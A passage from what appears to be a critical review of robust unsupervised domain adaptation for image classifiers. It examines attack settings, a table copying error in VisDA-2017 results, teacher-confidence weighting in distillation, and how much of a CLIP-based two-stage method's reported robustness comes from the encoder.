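Capping each task's attacked accuracy at its clean accuracy would lower disentangled DART's average attacked accuracy on Office-31 by only 0.1 points. Attacked accuracy above clean accuracy matters mainly as a sign that the attacks did not find the worst perturbations.

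The results for the undefended networks point to the same problem. Huang and colleagues set the perturbation limit to 0.1 and used 40 steps of 0.05. On pixel values between 0 and 1, this limit is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. If they applied it after the usual normalisation, it would still be about 6/255 on that scale. Yet undefended CDAN kept 18.5% accuracy on Office-Home under AutoAttack, whereas Wang and colleagues reduced an undefended DANN to 0.4% on the same dataset with a budget of 2/255.

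The step size may be part of the reason. If the attack starts from the clean image and moves in steps of half the limit, each pixel can take only five values: the original, and one or two steps above or below it. But even a coarse iterative attack should defeat an undefended network, so the step size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear which network the attack targets. The attack's formula refers to "the UDA classifier", which could mean the frozen teacher. If the test perturbations came from the teacher, the student would face only a black-box attack, which is much easier to withstand. This would help explain why the student lost so little accuracy, but not why undefended CDAN did so well against an attack on itself.

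The test labels are less of a concern. Huang and colleagues used pseudo-labels for the training attack and true labels for the test attack, which is standard.

The VisDA-2017 table appears to contain a copying error. In the row for disentangled DART with CDAN, the clean and attacked accuracies for the last six classes are identical to those for the first six classes with MDD. The row lists 97.9% clean accuracy on trucks, although the CDAN teacher scored 36.4%. Its averages, 77.0% clean and 76.9% under attack, also need checking.

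### Comparisons with other methods

Huang and colleagues compared these results with published figures for RFA, SRoUDA, UCAT and other methods, but the attacks differed and UCAT's figures are for held-out images.

In Huang and colleagues' separate AutoAttack comparison on Office-31, the averages for ARTUDA, RFA and SRoUDA match, after rounding, those that Yang and colleagues measured at 8/255 in the TAROT paper. Huang and colleagues probably took them from there. If so, the low ARTUDA scores are not an independent retest, and the doubts about Huang and colleagues' attack settings do not apply to them.

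Even on the published figures, disentangled DART was not clearly ahead of relaxed adversarial training, a 2023 method that adapts without source images. On Office-Home, disentangled DART with its best teacher scored 70.0% on clean images and 69.2% under attack, compared with 69.7% and 69.3% for relaxed adversarial training. On Office-31, relaxed adversarial training scored 87.7% both with and without an attack.

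Results on DomainNet are less favourable. Over 20 transfers between five of its domains, disentangled DART averaged 38.1% clean accuracy and 18.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 29.7% and 18.8% for SRoUDA. On the transfer from sketches to photographs, the student of an MCC teacher scored 52.0% on clean images and 48.7% under I-FGSM, but only 14.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

### When a confident teacher does harm

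Weighting the loss by the teacher's confidence favours predictions that are more likely to be correct, but these may not help a student become robust. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) identified a consistent group of training images that students of robust teachers cannot learn to classify robustly. They proved, in a theoretical model, that confident targets on these images make the student memorise noise, which eventually overpowers the useful signal and leaves the student robust on its training images but not on new ones. A teacher that is uncertain about these images avoids this because it puts less pressure on the student to fit them.

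The weights in disentangled DART protect against this only when the teacher is uncertain. An ordinary adaptation network can be very confident about a clean photograph that the student cannot classify robustly, and the photograph then keeps nearly its full weight. Huang and colleagues could not have detected the resulting overfitting because they tested on the training images. They also did not test the method without the weights.

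The teacher's confidence may be a bigger problem than its lack of robustness. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness, and that differences in network size do not fully explain this. But both papers study robust teachers, so their findings may not fully apply to an ordinary one.

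### Two stages with CLIP

*A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, by Sushant Dagaji Desale, Rahul Mishra and Ashutosh Kumar Sinha, divides the training differently, building robustness on the source in the first stage and extending it to the target in the second. The network is CLIP's image encoder with a new linear classifier on top. Training changes only the classifier and the encoder's last layer, called the projection.

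The first stage trains on clean and attacked source images with their true labels for ten epochs, meaning ten passes through the data. Only the classifier changes in the first two. The second stage has three cycles:

1. The current network labels the target images and keeps the labels whose confidence exceeds the threshold, which falls from 0.85 to 0.7 over the three cycles.
2. The selected target images join the labelled source images.
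3. The network trains on clean and attacked versions of both for two epochs.

What Desale and colleagues call reinforcement learning is ordinary training on pseudo-labels, so the network can still become more confident in its own mistakes.

The evidence for lowering the threshold is weak. On one Office-Home task, the falling threshold gave 63.3% clean accuracy and 53.9% under attack. Fixed thresholds of 0.85 and 0.7 both gave 60.6% clean accuracy, with 53.2% and 53.5% under attack, respectively. But a fixed threshold of 0.75 gave only 52.9% and 44.2%. There is no obvious reason for a value between 0.7 and 0.85 to do so much worse than both, so these differences may be mostly noise.

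The main results are averages over all transfers in each dataset, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under 20-step PGD second:

| Dataset | Test budget | Divergence-aware DART | CLIP with two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 2/255 | 56.5 / 40.7 | 69.4 / 54.5 |
| PACS | 2/255 | 85.7 / 73.3 | 86.5 / 77.3 |
| VisDA-2017 | 8/255 | 69.7 / 55.7 | 74.6 / 59.9 |

Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy here too. On PACS, after training on cartoons, the CLIP network scored 81.5% on clean sketches and 83.5% on attacked ones. The training budget is also uncertain, because the method description gives 8/255 but the algorithm gives 2/255.

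### How much comes from CLIP

The rival defences used a different network. The Office-Home results that Desale and colleagues report for them match those of Wang and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. CLIP can classify many target images without any adaptation.

*Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) and *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) both report that CLIP, without any training on Office-Home, averages 71.8% on the dataset with a ResNet-50 encoder and 82.4% with ViT-B/16. Desale and colleagues used ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches than ViT-B/16 and is usually somewhat less accurate. After both training stages, their network scored 69.4%, which is lower than even the ResNet-50 version scores without training on Office-Home.

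The other datasets show larger gaps. On the VisDA-2017 photographs, CLIP without further training reaches 84.4% or 88.9%, depending on the encoder, compared with 69.5% for the two-stage method. On PACS, the ViT-B/16 results in *BATCLIP* (2024) average 95.1% over the four domains, compared with 86.5% for the two-stage method. Higher clean accuracy than divergence-aware DART is therefore not evidence that the two-stage method adapts well to the target. The two stages seem to have reduced CLIP's original accuracy, although the comparison is inexact because the encoders differ.

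CLIP has almost no robustness without further training, so accuracy under attack must depend on that training. Two sets of results help separate the effect of the encoder from that of the second stage. All are averages over the transfers from artistic images to clip art and to product photographs, at a perturbation size of 2/255.

| Encoder | Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Attacked source images only | 47.0% | 30.9% |
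| ResNet-50 | Divergence-aware DART, clean source | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| CLIP | First stage only | 56.8% | 48.9% |
| CLIP | Both stages | 68.4% | 59.2% |

The first and third rows both use adversarial training on the source alone. Changing from ResNet-50 to CLIP raised accuracy by about 10 points on clean images and 18 points under attack. After the first stage, which used no target images, CLIP was slightly better than divergence-aware DART, which had used them. The second stage added 11.6 points on clean images and 10.3 points under attack. The training details and test images may also differ between the two studies, but the encoder could account for the entire lead over divergence-aware DART.

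The reported robustness is surprising for another reason. CLIP's projection is a matrix multiplication, so the projection and the classifier together are equivalent to a single linear layer on frozen features. An attacker can still move these features after that layer is trained, so training can only make the classifier depend less on the features that move most.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested how much robustness a linear layer can add. When they froze an ordinary ImageNet network and adversarially trained only the last layer, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 was below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. Starting from CLIP did not improve robustness. Adversarially training the whole network did better, and starting from a robust network did better still. Desale and colleagues, however,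 report 59.9% on VisDA-2017 under a stronger attack at 8/255. The number of classes cannot explain the difference, since VisDA-2017 has twelve and CIFAR-10 has ten.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports average robust accuracies of 35.6% to 38.4% for the same ViT-B/32 encoder after adversarial fine-tuning on web images and their captions, with a budget of 1/255. Those tests cover other datasets and use no training on the task itself, so lower scores are expected. Still, Desale and colleagues report 54.5% on Office-Home with twice the budget and most of the encoder frozen.

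One possible explanation is the scale of the perturbations. Desale and colleagues normalise the images with CLIP's own statistics, which divide each pixel value by about 0.27. If their attack adds perturbations after this step, a nominal budget of 8/255 is only about 2/255 on the original pixel scale. Testing the saved networks with AutoAttack on that original scale would settle this. The comparison would also need untrained CLIP and adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels, both with the same encoder, to measure what the two stages add.
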